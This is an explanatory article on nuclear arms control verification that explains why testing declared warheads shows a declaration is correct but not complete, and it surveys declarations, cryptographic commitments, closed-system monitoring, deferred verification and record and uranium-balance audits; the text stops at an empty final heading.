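# Testing individual nuclear warheads and verifying that a stockpile declaration is complete

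## What testing presented warheads can and cannot show

In nuclear warhead verification, another state or an international body checks what a state says about its nuclear weapons. A warhead is the explosive part of such a weapon, which a missile or an aircraft carries to its target. Its energy comes first from splitting the nuclei of plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), neither of which occurs naturally in useful amounts. Reactors make plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel. Enrichment plants make HEU by raising the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent in natural uranium to at least 20 percent, and usually to around 90 percent for weapons. Obtaining these fissile materials is the hard part of building a bomb, so an account of a state's arsenal has to cover its stocks of material as well as its finished warheads.

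Warheads contain small quantities of plutonium or HEU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, which is enough for a first weapon after allowing for losses in processing. For a state with experience of building warheads, analysts commonly assume about 4 kg of plutonium per warhead, though designs vary and their exact contents are secret.

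An inspector must judge whether a declaration is both correct and complete. It is correct if everything in it is as described, so that each object listed as a warhead is one. It is complete if the state has left out nothing that belongs in it. States are unlikely to accept deep cuts without evidence of both, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014), the work of some twenty technical and policy specialists. Physicists have made progress on correctness by showing in the laboratory that an inspector can confirm that two hidden objects match without learning what is inside either. Better tests of the objects presented do not establish completeness, because they cannot show whether the state left others out.

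### Treaties that counted missiles

For decades inspectors hardly had to face either question, because the treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, bombers and launchers. These are large and hard to hide, and their number is a fair guide to how many warheads a state could deliver. Warheads are small, easy to conceal and highly secret. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) describes the counting rule in START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which credited each deployed missile or bomber of a given type with a set number of warheads. A few inspections a year confirmed that a selected missile carried no more than its type allowed. No agreement limited the strategic warheads in storage or obliged either side to declare how many warheads it had in total. As one result, some official US estimates of the Russian stockpile were uncertain by as much as plus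 or minus 5,000 weapons.

The United States tried to close this gap in the 1990s. In June 1995 it gave Russia a draft agreement for a confidential exchange of total inventories of warheads and fissile material, with yearly dismantlement figures back to 1980 and material production back to 1970. Russia declined to discuss it. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a future START III should cover warhead inventories and the destruction of warheads, but negotiations on that treaty never started, according to the National Academies.

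New START, the last treaty in the line, entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Unlike its predecessors, it let inspectors count the actual warheads on randomly selected delivery vehicles. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and two data exchanges (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but still observed the limits (Drozdenko, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026). The last exchanges showed 2,893 deployed warheads for the two countries combined, but the treaty neither limited nor counted strategic warheads in storage, tactical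 weapons or retired warheads (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026).

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, so there is no binding limit on the American or Russian arsenal and no treaty under which anyone could test a warhead. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep informally to the central limits for another year and that the United States had given no formal answer. President Trump called for a better treaty instead. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) recounts in *Kremlin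 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) records no timetable or plan for arms control talks.

Liang writes that one American complaint about New START is that it left out tactical weapons, of which Russia has more. If a successor treaty covered these weapons, it could not rely on silos and submarines as proxies for warheads. Inspectors would have to check the warheads themselves, including those in storage.

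### Authenticating a warhead without seeing inside it

Item authentication tests whether a single presented object is the kind of warhead or component that its owner declares it to be. This would be easy if the inspector could open the object, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that, because details such as the ratio of yield to mass or the methods of miniaturisation would help someone else build a bomb sooner. Kowitt and colleagues add that a state may lose confidence in its own deterrent if an adversary can model its weapons precisely.

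One older approach is the information barrier, a sealed system that takes sensitive measurements but displays only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the system leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass fakes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that, as of 2014, no inspecting party had managed to authenticate such a system after its use on a classified item. Some systems test for agreed attributes, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium, which lets the host know exactly which fakes would pass. Others use a template, checking whether the object matches a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, suggest that inspectors could obtain this reference by arriving unannounced at a missile base, picking a warhead at random from a deployed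 missile and holding it in joint custody with the host from then on. The warhead would presumably be real, because the country relies on those missiles for deterrence.

A zero-knowledge protocol is a procedure that convinces an inspector that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice has two bags holding equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She takes ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that every pair matches, so he has good reason to trust the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held equal numbers.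 He cannot work out how many marbles she added because he never knew how many were already in those buckets.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a version that uses neutrons. A neutron beam passes through the object and leaves bubbles in an array of detectors, more where the object is thin and fewer where it is dense. Because that pattern would be a picture of the design, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the complement of the reference object's pattern. With a genuine item in the beam, the preload and the new bubbles add up to the same total in every detector, which is also the total the inspector would expect with no object in the beam. She sees a flat image with random noise unless the item is a fake, which leaves an excess or a deficit of bubbles in some of the detectors.

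To deter cheating, the inspector chooses at random, at the last minute, which preloaded set goes with which object. A host who has made a special preload to suit a fake is relying on her to pair the two by chance. With one reference and one fake, that chance is one in two, and Glaser (2015) accordingly puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. With ten objects, nine of them fakes, the host has at best a one-in-ten chance that the reference gets the only genuine preload. If the measurement also misses a mismatch a tenth of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which Philippe and colleagues think may be low enough to deter cheating. Repeating the test lowers this probability further.

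Their trial used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warhead parts, and about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The genuine arrangement gave the flat result, and three of four altered arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was detected less clearly (p = 0.013). The fast neutrons in the beam scatter in nearly the same way from most of the heavy elements concerned, so Hecla and Danagoulian warn that a copy in depleted uranium might pass for a plutonium component. They propose slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies. Kowitt and colleagues have since used such neutrons to tell HEU plates from depleted uranium, with a counting circuit of about 500 simple analogue parts and no digital chip in which to hide anything. Plates and cubes are much simpler than a warhead in its container, but nothing in these results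 suggests that the methods could not work on one.

A template comparison proves only that objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that every item a state declares could be identical to all the others and also to an empty container. The inspector's confidence therefore depends on where the reference warhead came from and on unbroken custody of it since then.

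### Why a perfect test leaves completeness open

Suppose that engineers overcome all of this and the test never errs. Let D be the set of items that the state declares to be warheads, and S the set of warheads it actually has. Correctness means that every declared item is one of the state's warheads (D ⊆ S), and completeness means that the state has declared every warhead it has (S ⊆ D). An item test establishes whether a member of D is also in S, so an inspector who tests every member of D can determine whether the declaration is correct. She learns nothing direct about completeness, because the state does not present hidden warheads for testing.

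Testing genuine declared warheads should not change the odds an inspector gives to a hidden set H relative to an honest declaration. Whether the state's stock is exactly the declared set D or D plus H, she draws her sample from the same genuine items, so any given run of results is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them.

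(The technical papers use one of these words differently. In cryptography, "completeness" means that a genuine item passes with high probability, and "soundness" that a fake fails. A protocol can have both properties and still have no bearing on whether the list of items is complete.)

The difference shows up sharply in sampling. Say that a state declares 1,000 items and 20 of them are fakes. The inspector tests n items chosen at random. The chance that she misses every fake is the number of ways to draw n items from the 980 genuine ones, divided by the number of ways to draw n from all 1,000:

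P(no fake found) = C(980, n) / C(1000, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula for sampling without replacement. It is easier to compute as a product of twenty factors, one for each fake:

(1000 − n)/1000 × (999 − n)/999 × … × (981 − n)/981

The chance of missing every fake is 5.09 percent with 137 tests and 4.97 percent with 138. The inspector therefore needs to test 138 items, fewer than one in seven, for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake. This number depends heavily on how many fakes there are. She needs only 29 tests if there are 100 fakes, but 950 if there is just one. Imperfect tests raise the number only modestly. If each test had a one-in-ten chance of missing a fake, she would need 154 tests instead of 138.

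Suppose all 1,000 declared items are genuine, but 20 more real warheads are in a warehouse that is not on the list. The chance of finding a fake is then zero, whether the inspector tests 138 declared items or all 1,000. Every declared item could pass while the 20 undeclared warheads go undetected. At 4 kg each, those warheads would hold 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities.

In *Verification Challenges*, Acton (2011) is fairly optimistic that a "good enough" way of verifying the dismantlement of declared warheads is attainable, and he therefore doubts that a cheating state would try to beat it. Leaving some warheads off the list is simpler, since they are small and easy to move, and shielding can mask their radiation. The state could also hold back plutonium or HEU, or produce more at a secret plant. Acton regards hidden stocks as the biggest single obstacle to verifying disarmament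 and the problem that has had the least attention.

### What item tests contribute, and what the inspector must add

Item tests can stop a state from passing off dummies as real warheads. Suppose that a treaty requires a state with 1,000 warheads to dismantle 200. Without authentication, the state could present 200 dummies, get credit for the reduction and keep its whole arsenal. If every object counted towards the 200 must be authenticated as a real warhead, a state that wants a secret reserve must either have left warheads out of its declaration from the start or build new ones.

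A template comparison can also expose skimming, the removal of some of a warhead's plutonium. In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect when 800 grams were missing from a pit, the hollow plutonium core of a warhead. An attribute test would miss this if the remaining mass still exceeded the agreed minimum, and five such removals would yield 4 kg of plutonium.

These gains last only if the inspector knows that the item she tested in March is the one the state dismantles in October. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore lists two requirements besides authentication. Each item needs a unique identifier, so that nobody can count it twice or swap in a fake, and monitoring has to continue without a break until dismantlement is final. D is then a dependable record of the declared warheads, but it does not cover any undeclared ones.

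Evidence about the rest of S has to come from outside D. The inspector first needs a baseline declaration of all the warheads and fissile material the state holds, in a form the state cannot quietly revise later. A cryptographic commitment can fix entries that the state is not yet willing to reveal. She then has to audit the operating records behind the declaration and estimate from old reactors, enrichment plants and waste how much plutonium and HEU the state ever produced. Subtracting known removals from that estimate gives the stock that should exist, and if the declared stock is smaller, she has grounds to look further.

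Acton cautions that some discrepancy would be inevitable even if a state had declared everything. The inspector therefore has to work out how many warheads the state could hide within the uncertainty of her estimate. She also needs the right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice, and enough information from satellites, intelligence and open sources to choose them.

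## Drawing up a baseline declaration that can be checked

Inspectors measure every later change in a state's holdings against its baseline declaration. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that a first version could give just three totals, for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Governments have occasionally volunteered such figures. In April 2014, for example, the United States announced a stockpile of 4,804 warheads. Of the recognised nuclear-weapon states, only the United States and Britain have published the size of their military stocks of fissile material, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*.

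Governments are disclosing less about their nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, note that Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop disclosing its warhead numbers, and that the end of New START cut off official data on American and Russian deployments. They estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, but such estimates are imprecise. The head of US Strategic Command said in March that Russia's stockpile included about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer. The 200-warhead gap is ten times the hidden reserve of 20 warheads in the earlier example, so outside estimates alone could not reveal such a reserve.

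### Warheads, fissile material or both

A count of warheads is the more direct measure of an arsenal, and a state presumably knows the exact figure, but deciding what counts as a warhead is difficult. Fetter notes in *Stockpile declarations* that START I defined a warhead only as a unit of account, not as a physical object. Treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones also cover unassembled and partly assembled devices, so a declaration on that model would need a rule for when a half-dismantled warhead stops counting as a warhead. Fetter suggests counting it until the state has destroyed a vital part, such as the high explosive, or has moved the plutonium and HEU components into separate storage.

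A declaration of material makes this problem less important, because the plutonium in a warhead stays in the account after dismantlement. It also covers the large amount of material outside warheads. The standard estimates come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unused HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU (89 percent) were in weapons or available for them, compared with 140 tonnes of the plutonium (25 percent). Russia has about 88 tonnes of this weapons plutonium, the United States 38.4, France about 6, Britain 3.2, China about 3, and every other state less than one.

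If each of the world's 12,187 warheads contained 4 kg of plutonium, they would hold about 49 tonnes in total. This crude estimate implies that some 90 tonnes of the plutonium available for weapons are not in warheads. Declarations limited to warheads would leave out that plutonium, which is enough for more than 20,000 new warheads.

The remaining 430 tonnes of plutonium are either civilian or covered by the owner's pledge not to use them in weapons. Only 165 of these tonnes are under international safeguards or other monitoring. Nine states agreed in 1997 to declare their civilian plutonium every year. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists about 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024. The declarations are voluntary, and China stopped making them after 2016.

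A state cannot measure its nuclear material as exactly as it can count its warheads. Some plutonium clings to tanks, pipes and ventilation ducts, where it is hard to measure accurately. Fetter therefore expects a gap, called the inventory difference, between the amount that should exist according to a state's records and the amount it can measure. He advises states to admit this gap at the outset, because a later correction would look suspicious. A state could also declare a range, such as 95 to 105 tonnes of plutonium. That would be honest, but the ten-tonne range would be enough for 2,500 warheads at 4 kg each.

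An inspector gains most from having both declarations, because she can check one against the other. When a state dismantles 100 warheads, its stock of plutonium outside warheads should rise by a plausible amount, and its total stock of material limits how many warheads it could build. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees some use in a partial declaration, such as one covering only the plutonium from retired warheads, when a state refuses to declare everything. Inspectors would get practice but could not judge whether the state's declarations were complete beyond that category.

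### How much detail to give

Fetter arranges declarations in four levels of detail and expects states to move from one to the next as their arsenals shrink and their trust in each other grows.

| What the state declares | What inspectors can check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Totals of warheads, plutonium and HEU | Rough agreement with intelligence estimates | The size of the arsenal |
| 2. Totals by type and status, such as deployed or in reserve | Agreement with the missiles, bombers and submarines they can count | The make-up of the force and the size of its reserve |
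| 3. Totals for each site | The number present at any named site | Where the weapons are |
| 4. Every item, with its serial number, location and status | Any single item, chosen at random | The whereabouts of each warhead and, if included, its history |

On-site inspection becomes possible only at the third level, because an inspector must know where to go and how many warheads she should find there. The fourth level gives her the numbered list needed for the random sampling described earlier. Fetter regards a complete list of this kind as a precondition for any agreement to abolish nuclear weapons.

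The main objection to naming sites is that it could help an enemy destroy the arsenal in a surprise attack. Britain, France, Russia and the United States can tolerate this risk because they keep submarines at sea that nobody can target. For a state without such forces, even declaring only the total can be dangerous. If a rival has located 60 warheads and then learns that 60 is the total, it knows it has found them all. In the early 2000s, Fetter thought this ruled out all but the most general declaration by China. The objection has probably weakened somewhat since then. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has about 620 warheads, and they cite American officials as saying that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry some of them.

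Site totals can also reveal design information. If a state declares that a bunker holds 50 warheads of one type and 200 kg of plutonium, anyone can work out that each warhead contains 4 kg. Nuclear-armed states may be willing to tell each other this, since they already know how to build advanced weapons, but they have good reason to keep it from everyone else. A state can avoid the problem by declaring warheads site by site and the plutonium inside them only as a national total covering many types.

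### Including the past

A declaration can cover past years as well as the present. For warheads, Fetter proposes that states give the number assembled, the number dismantled and the number in stock for every year since their first nuclear test. These figures have to satisfy a simple identity:

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + assembled − dismantled

The same identity holds for plutonium and HEU, with production in place of assembly, and with consumption and losses in place of dismantlement.

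Suppose a state wants to keep 20 warheads off its list. If it declares only current totals, it has to falsify one number. If it must also declare its warhead history, it has to subtract 20 from the number assembled or add 20 to the number dismantled. It also has to make its plutonium account match, because the hidden warheads contain 80 kg of plutonium. If it claims to have dismantled them, it should be able to show the recovered plutonium. If it claims never to have built them, it has to understate how much plutonium its reactors made, or overstate how much went into waste and nuclear tests. Inspectors can check each of these false figures against operating records, old intelligence and the reactors themselves.

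Fetter thinks historical data are a better guide to completeness than surprise inspections, because a state that hides warheads carefully leaves few clues about where to look. Sharing the data, however, exposes decades of the state's poor bookkeeping, and honest errors may look like cheating. Evidence is also lost over time, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges states to preserve their records now and to interview retired staff while they are still alive.

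### Tags and the untagged warhead

A tag is a unique identifier attached to an object, or a feature of the object itself, that nobody can copy or transfer without leaving traces. Every surface has its own microscopic pattern, which can serve as a tag. Inspectors can also apply a bar-coded label or a holographic image and cover it with tamper-proof tape. The IAEA routinely tags civilian nuclear material, and START I provided for tags on mobile missiles. Fetter expects no serious difficulty in tagging warhead canisters, though inspectors would then have to ensure that nobody opens a canister and changes its contents.

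Tagging every declared warhead makes it much easier to prove a violation after finding a hidden warhead, but it does not help inspectors find one. Suppose an inspector finds a warhead in a remote bunker. Without tags, the host can say that it is one of the 1,000 declared warheads and arrived last week, and she would have to count all the others at the same time to prove otherwise. If every declared warhead carries a tag, a single untagged warhead is direct evidence of a violation, even without a count.

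### Fixing a secret list with a commitment

Few states would hand over a list of every warhead and its location. A cryptographic commitment lets a state fix such a list now and reveal it later, one entry at a time. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash of a known text, but nobody can feasibly recover an unknown text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash.

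Take an invented state that has five warheads and lists four of them:

| Entry | Warhead | Site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W-01 | North base | Deployed |
| 2 | W-02 | North base | Reserve |
| 3 | W-03 | South depot | Reserve |
| 4 | W-04 | South depot | Awaiting dismantlement |

The fifth warhead, W-05, is in a warehouse that does not appear on the list. The commitment then works as follows.

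1. The state adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result, which gives four hashes, h1 to h4. Without the random numbers, an inspector could hash every plausible combination of warhead, site and status until she hit a match.
2. The state joins h1 to h2 and hashes the pair to get h12. It does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and then hashes h12 and h34 together. The final hash is the root, R, and the whole structure is known as a Merkle tree.
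3. The state gives R to the inspector, who records the date. She cannot read any of the entries from it.
4. A year later she asks to see entry 3. The state gives her the text of that entry, its random number, and the hashes h4 and h12. From the first two she computes h3, from h3 and h4 she computes h34, and from h12 and h34 she computes the root. If the result equals R, entry 3 was on the list from the start. She has learned nothing about what the other three entries contain.

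The state can no longer change its entries undetected. If it now claims that W-03 was listed at North base, the altered entry produces a different h3 and therefore a root other than R. To hide the change, the state would have to find a second text that produces the same R, which is computationally infeasible.

The declaration omits W-05, but all four of its entries open correctly, and the inspector can visit both sites and find everything in order. An honest state with only four warheads would have computed the same R from the same entries and random numbers, so she cannot determine from R whether a fifth warhead exists.

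The commitment still helps somewhat with W-05, even though that warhead is missing from the list. The state had to fix its list before it knew where the inspector would look or what her government had seen by satellite, so it cannot add W-05 when she gets close. If she does find the warhead, the state has no entry to open for it and cannot claim that the list was out of date.

Fetter describes a staged version in which Russia and the United States would regularly exchange complete but encrypted lists. They would first give each other keys that unlock only the totals, then keys for the figures by type and site, and later keys for a random sample of individual items. Each side could gain confidence that the whole list was correct while most of it remained secret.

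### Warhead passports and zero-knowledge proofs

Warheads are moved, repaired and eventually retired, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a prototype that keeps the list current. Each warhead has a "passport", a secret table to which its owner adds a row whenever something happens to the warhead. The row records the time, the place, the operation, the staff responsible and the identity of certain parts, including those that wear out, such as the tritium supply and the battery. It also contains the root of the previous row, so nobody can alter an old row without breaking the chain of rows that follows it.

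For every new row, the owner sends the other country a commitment to the row, made with a Merkle tree as in the example above, and a zero-knowledge proof that the row follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. These rules require, for instance, that time run forwards, that a journey take a reasonable number of hours, and that dismantlement happen only at designated plants. The proof is a zkSNARK, a type that is very short and requires no further exchange between the two sides. In the prototype, a proof takes about 37 minutes to prepare and 23 milliseconds to check. Since neither Washington nor Moscow trusts the other's standard hash function, the system uses an American and a Russian one side by side.

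At agreed intervals, each country can challenge the other to open selected fields of a past row. Suppose Russia asks about one American update and learns that it records maintenance at Pantex, the warhead plant in Texas. If the opened fields include the link to the previous row, Russia also learns which earlier update concerned the same warhead. Some violations of the rules will be innocent. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows and Russia cannot produce the normal proof. Russia then has to flag an exception and explain it, and the United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

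The proofs cover individual events. None of the representative rules in the paper compares the total number of warheads with a treaty limit, and the stream of updates does not show how many warheads there are until challenges begin to link the updates. Designers could presumably add a proof that the number of active passports stays below a cap, but it would miss any warhead without a passport. In the invented state, W-05 has no passport and generates no updates, so the proofs about the other four warheads are all valid and the state appears to comply with a limit of four when it has five.

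Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that the system depends on accurate data from the US and Russian inventory databases, DIAMONDS and AICMS. They argue that both governments have strong reasons to keep these accurate, because a false entry could lead to a lost or stolen warhead and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistency. This argument is persuasive for warheads in regular service, because many people handle them and their records need frequent updates. It is weaker for a small reserve that never moves, since a state could keep its main database accurate for 1,000 warheads and store the records of another 20 separately in a safe.

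### Closing the system around the warheads

*Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, proposes a way to make such a reserve physically difficult to keep. American and Russian warheads stay within a closed system. They are stored at a limited number of guarded sites and travel on approved routes, and only certified cranes, forklifts, trucks and railcars may handle them. Each state would declare all of these sites, routes and equipment. Safety rules forbid attaching sensors to the warheads, so the sensors would go on the equipment and on the gates of storage sites.

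A warhead enters the system when the agency that built it hands it over to the military, and its passport starts with this transfer. It leaves the system when the military returns it for disassembly. In between, every movement should appear in both the passport and the sensor data. If a forklift's sensor records a lift that matches no passport, inspectors can ask for an explanation. START I applied a similar principle to mobile missiles. With certain exceptions, the presence of a missile outside a designated area was itself a violation.

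Pomper and colleagues argue that a state could not keep even one warhead outside this system for more than a couple of weeks before it needed lifting gear, climate control and reliable guards. A state that wanted a secret reserve would have to build and hide a second closed system. Unlike the cryptographic methods, this gives inspectors some chance of finding warheads that are missing from the list, because a hidden warhead needs people and machines that satellites or informants might notice. How good that chance is depends on how much upkeep a dormant warhead needs. The team includes people with years of experience of Russian storage sites, but their evidence comes from how militaries look after warheads in normal times, and a state set on cheating might accept lower safety standards.

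The scheme also covers only assembled warheads, so plutonium and HEU outside them need a separate account. It leaves out warheads mounted on strategic missiles and bombers because New START already provided procedures for inspecting them. Now that New START has ended, a new agreement would have to supply those procedures. Pomper and colleagues aim for a high probability of detecting a significant violation, not certainty.

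### Deferring the check

States would have to reveal something about their warheads under the designs described so far, if only in coded form. Podvig (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, assumes that nuclear-armed states will never allow access to the material in deployed warheads or in classified components. Podvig and Rodgers (2017), in *Deferred Verification*, proposed a way to make a binding declaration of all fissile material without such access, as part of a treaty banning further production for weapons.

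VCDNP's *Deferred Verification* (2019) describes a scheme in which a state divides its nuclear material into two segments. The open segment contains civilian material and every plant capable of producing plutonium or HEU, and inspectors can measure its contents. The closed segment contains warheads and everything else that is classified. Inspectors do not enter it, but the state declares exactly how much material is inside and may never add any. When the state dismantles a warhead, it converts the material to an unclassified form and moves it to the open segment, where inspectors weigh it. Once the closed segment is empty, inspectors can examine it too.

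An exact figure for the closed segment is a reasonable demand. Finished components are discrete objects, and the state knows precisely how much plutonium they contain, as Fetter notes. The large uncertainties are in pipes, tanks and waste, which mostly belong in the open segment. The arrangement also requires neither new technology nor warhead authentication.

This approach delays the detection of a false declaration. Suppose a state declares 30 tonnes of plutonium in its closed segment but actually has 31. Inspectors could confirm every kilogram of the first 20 tonnes it releases over the years, but their measurements would be just as consistent with a stock of 31 tonnes as with one of 30. The discrepancy comes to light only when the state has released 30 tonnes and inspectors ask to see the empty buildings, and by then the state may have moved the extra tonne elsewhere. Glaser and Patton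 (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, call this the "closed-segment hedge". They warn that it could shield hidden material or warheads for decades and give the cheating state a sudden military advantage once everyone else has disarmed.

Glaser and Patton suggest several ways to reduce the danger. The state could split the closed segment into smaller zones, declare an exact amount for each and empty them one by one, so that the first full check comes much sooner. Cameras or tethered balloons could monitor a zone from outside to confirm that nothing leaves unannounced. Inspectors could also control the whole perimeter around the last few sites, which Glaser and Patton find attractive once the closed stock is down to about 1,000 kg. If all of that were plutonium, it would still be enough for 250 warheads at 4 kg each, so what happened before the perimeter went up would matter a great deal.

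Inspectors can also check the closed segment without entering it. They make their own estimate of the total stock that should exist and subtract what they measure in the open segment. The remainder should equal the figure the state declared for the closed segment. In the example, the extra tonne would appear as a discrepancy in the first year instead of the last, provided the inspectors' estimate of past production was accurate enough to reveal a difference of one tonne.

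## Auditing records and enriched uranium: the South African case

Any estimate of how much weapons material a state has produced starts with its records. Inspectors can audit the operating records of the plants that made plutonium, HEU and warheads. A state that has left warheads off its list has to make these records fit its false history. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study from the US National Academies, notes that such a state could, for instance, record the missing warheads as detonated in nuclear tests.

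### Checking whether the records are genuine

A forensic examination of the original paper records should reveal recent alterations. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, also suggests comparing the paper, ink and officials' signatures with documents of known date. Real plants have breakdowns and rushes, so an assembly rate that barely changes from month to month may have been made up afterwards. An unexplained period of low assembly or heavy dismantlement is also suspicious.

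Inspectors can then compare records from different places. An enrichment plant's production log should agree with its deliveries of uranium and, for older plants that use a lot of power, with its electricity consumption. The National Research Council also recommends checking archived satellite photographs. If they show large numbers of weapons leaving an assembly plant in a month when its log records hardly any work, the state would need to explain the discrepancy.

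A determined state might still get past these checks. Fetter thinks that people who knew a plant intimately could invent an internally consistent false history, though it would be difficult. Digital records are easy to alter and may be impossible to authenticate.

Genuine records can also be wrong. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined wartime papers on graphite, a material that slows neutrons in some reactors. American and German scientists had both used an incorrect value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which undermines the accuracy of all the wartime data. Many papers from the early years of Britain's weapons programme no longer exist, and some surviving figures lack units of mass, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*.

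### A trial audit in Norway

Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, tested a record audit on JEEP II, a two-megawatt civilian research reactor at Kjeller that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators wrote readings in a logbook at least once an hour. Mechanical recorders also traced sensor readings on rolls of paper, about 700 metres in a typical year, until digital recorders replaced them. All the logbooks survive, but only about 75 of the paper rolls do. The label on the rolls' shelf instructs staff to discard them after five years.

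The team chose a week in early 2010 and tried to work out when the reactor had been running. A paper roll recorded the temperature of the cooling water entering and leaving the core, which differed by 6.15°C at full power. A digital file recorded the electric current in radiation detectors around the reactor tank. These records showed that on 6 February the reactor ran at full power but shut down six times in 24 hours. Over the whole week, it released 9.36 megawatt-days of energy. By Fetter's rule of thumb, a reactor built to make plutonium produces roughly one gram per megawatt-day, so inspectors could use logs like these to estimate how much plutonium such a reactor had made.

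The two instruments work independently and measure different things, so a forger would have to alter both records consistently, along with the handwritten logbook. The team also published a hash of the digital file, which will reveal any changes made after July 2021 but not earlier ones.

For handwritten pages, examiners can check whether the ink contains compounds that were on sale at the time, and how far it has degraded. They can also look for the faint impressions that a pen leaves on the sheets underneath, which are detectable up to seven layers down and as much as 60 years later. These impressions help establish the order in which the pages were written. The age of the paper is less useful, since a forger could use old blank sheets.

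JEEP II was an easy case because its design never changed, its owner was willing, and an experienced member of staff was there to explain the entries. Reistad and colleagues expect that if serious doubts about a set of records persisted, inspectors would give the records little weight and turn to physical samples instead. They also wonder why a cheating state would forge records when it could simply say it had lost them.

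### The uranium balance

Enrichment gives auditors a further check, because uranium that enters a plant has to come out again. The plant splits natural uranium, the feed, into an enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, the tails. If HEU is the only product, two equations must hold, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

F = H + T

x_F F = x_H H + x_T T

F, H and T are the masses of feed, HEU and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material, known as its assay. The National Research Council gives this example:

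| | Mass | Assay | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 kg | 0.71% | 7.1 kg |
| HEU | 4 kg | 90% | 3.6 kg |
| Tails | 996 kg | 0.35% | 3.5 kg |

An inspector can weigh whatever HEU the state presents. To find out how much there should be, she subtracts the uranium-235 left in the tails from the uranium-235 in the feed. The tails hold nearly half of the uranium-235, spread through about 250 times as much material as the HEU, so she has to know their assay very precisely. If it is 0.36 percent instead of 0.35, each tonne of tails contains 0.1 kg more uranium-235 than she thought, and the corresponding HEU should contain 0.1 kg less, an error of almost 3 percent. South Africa had about 370 tonnes of tails, for which the same error amounts to 37 kg of uranium-235, or about one and a half significant quantities.

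The percentage error in the HEU estimate is the error in the tails assay divided by the gap between the feed and tails assays (x_F − x_T). An inefficient plant leaves more uranium-235 in the tails, which narrows this gap and makes the plant harder to audit. With tails at 0.35 percent, the gap is 0.36 percentage points. South Africa's tails averaged 0.456 percent, leaving a gap of only 0.255 points, so an error of 0.01 points in the tails assay produces an error of almost 4 percent in the HEU estimate.

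### Telling which product the tails came from

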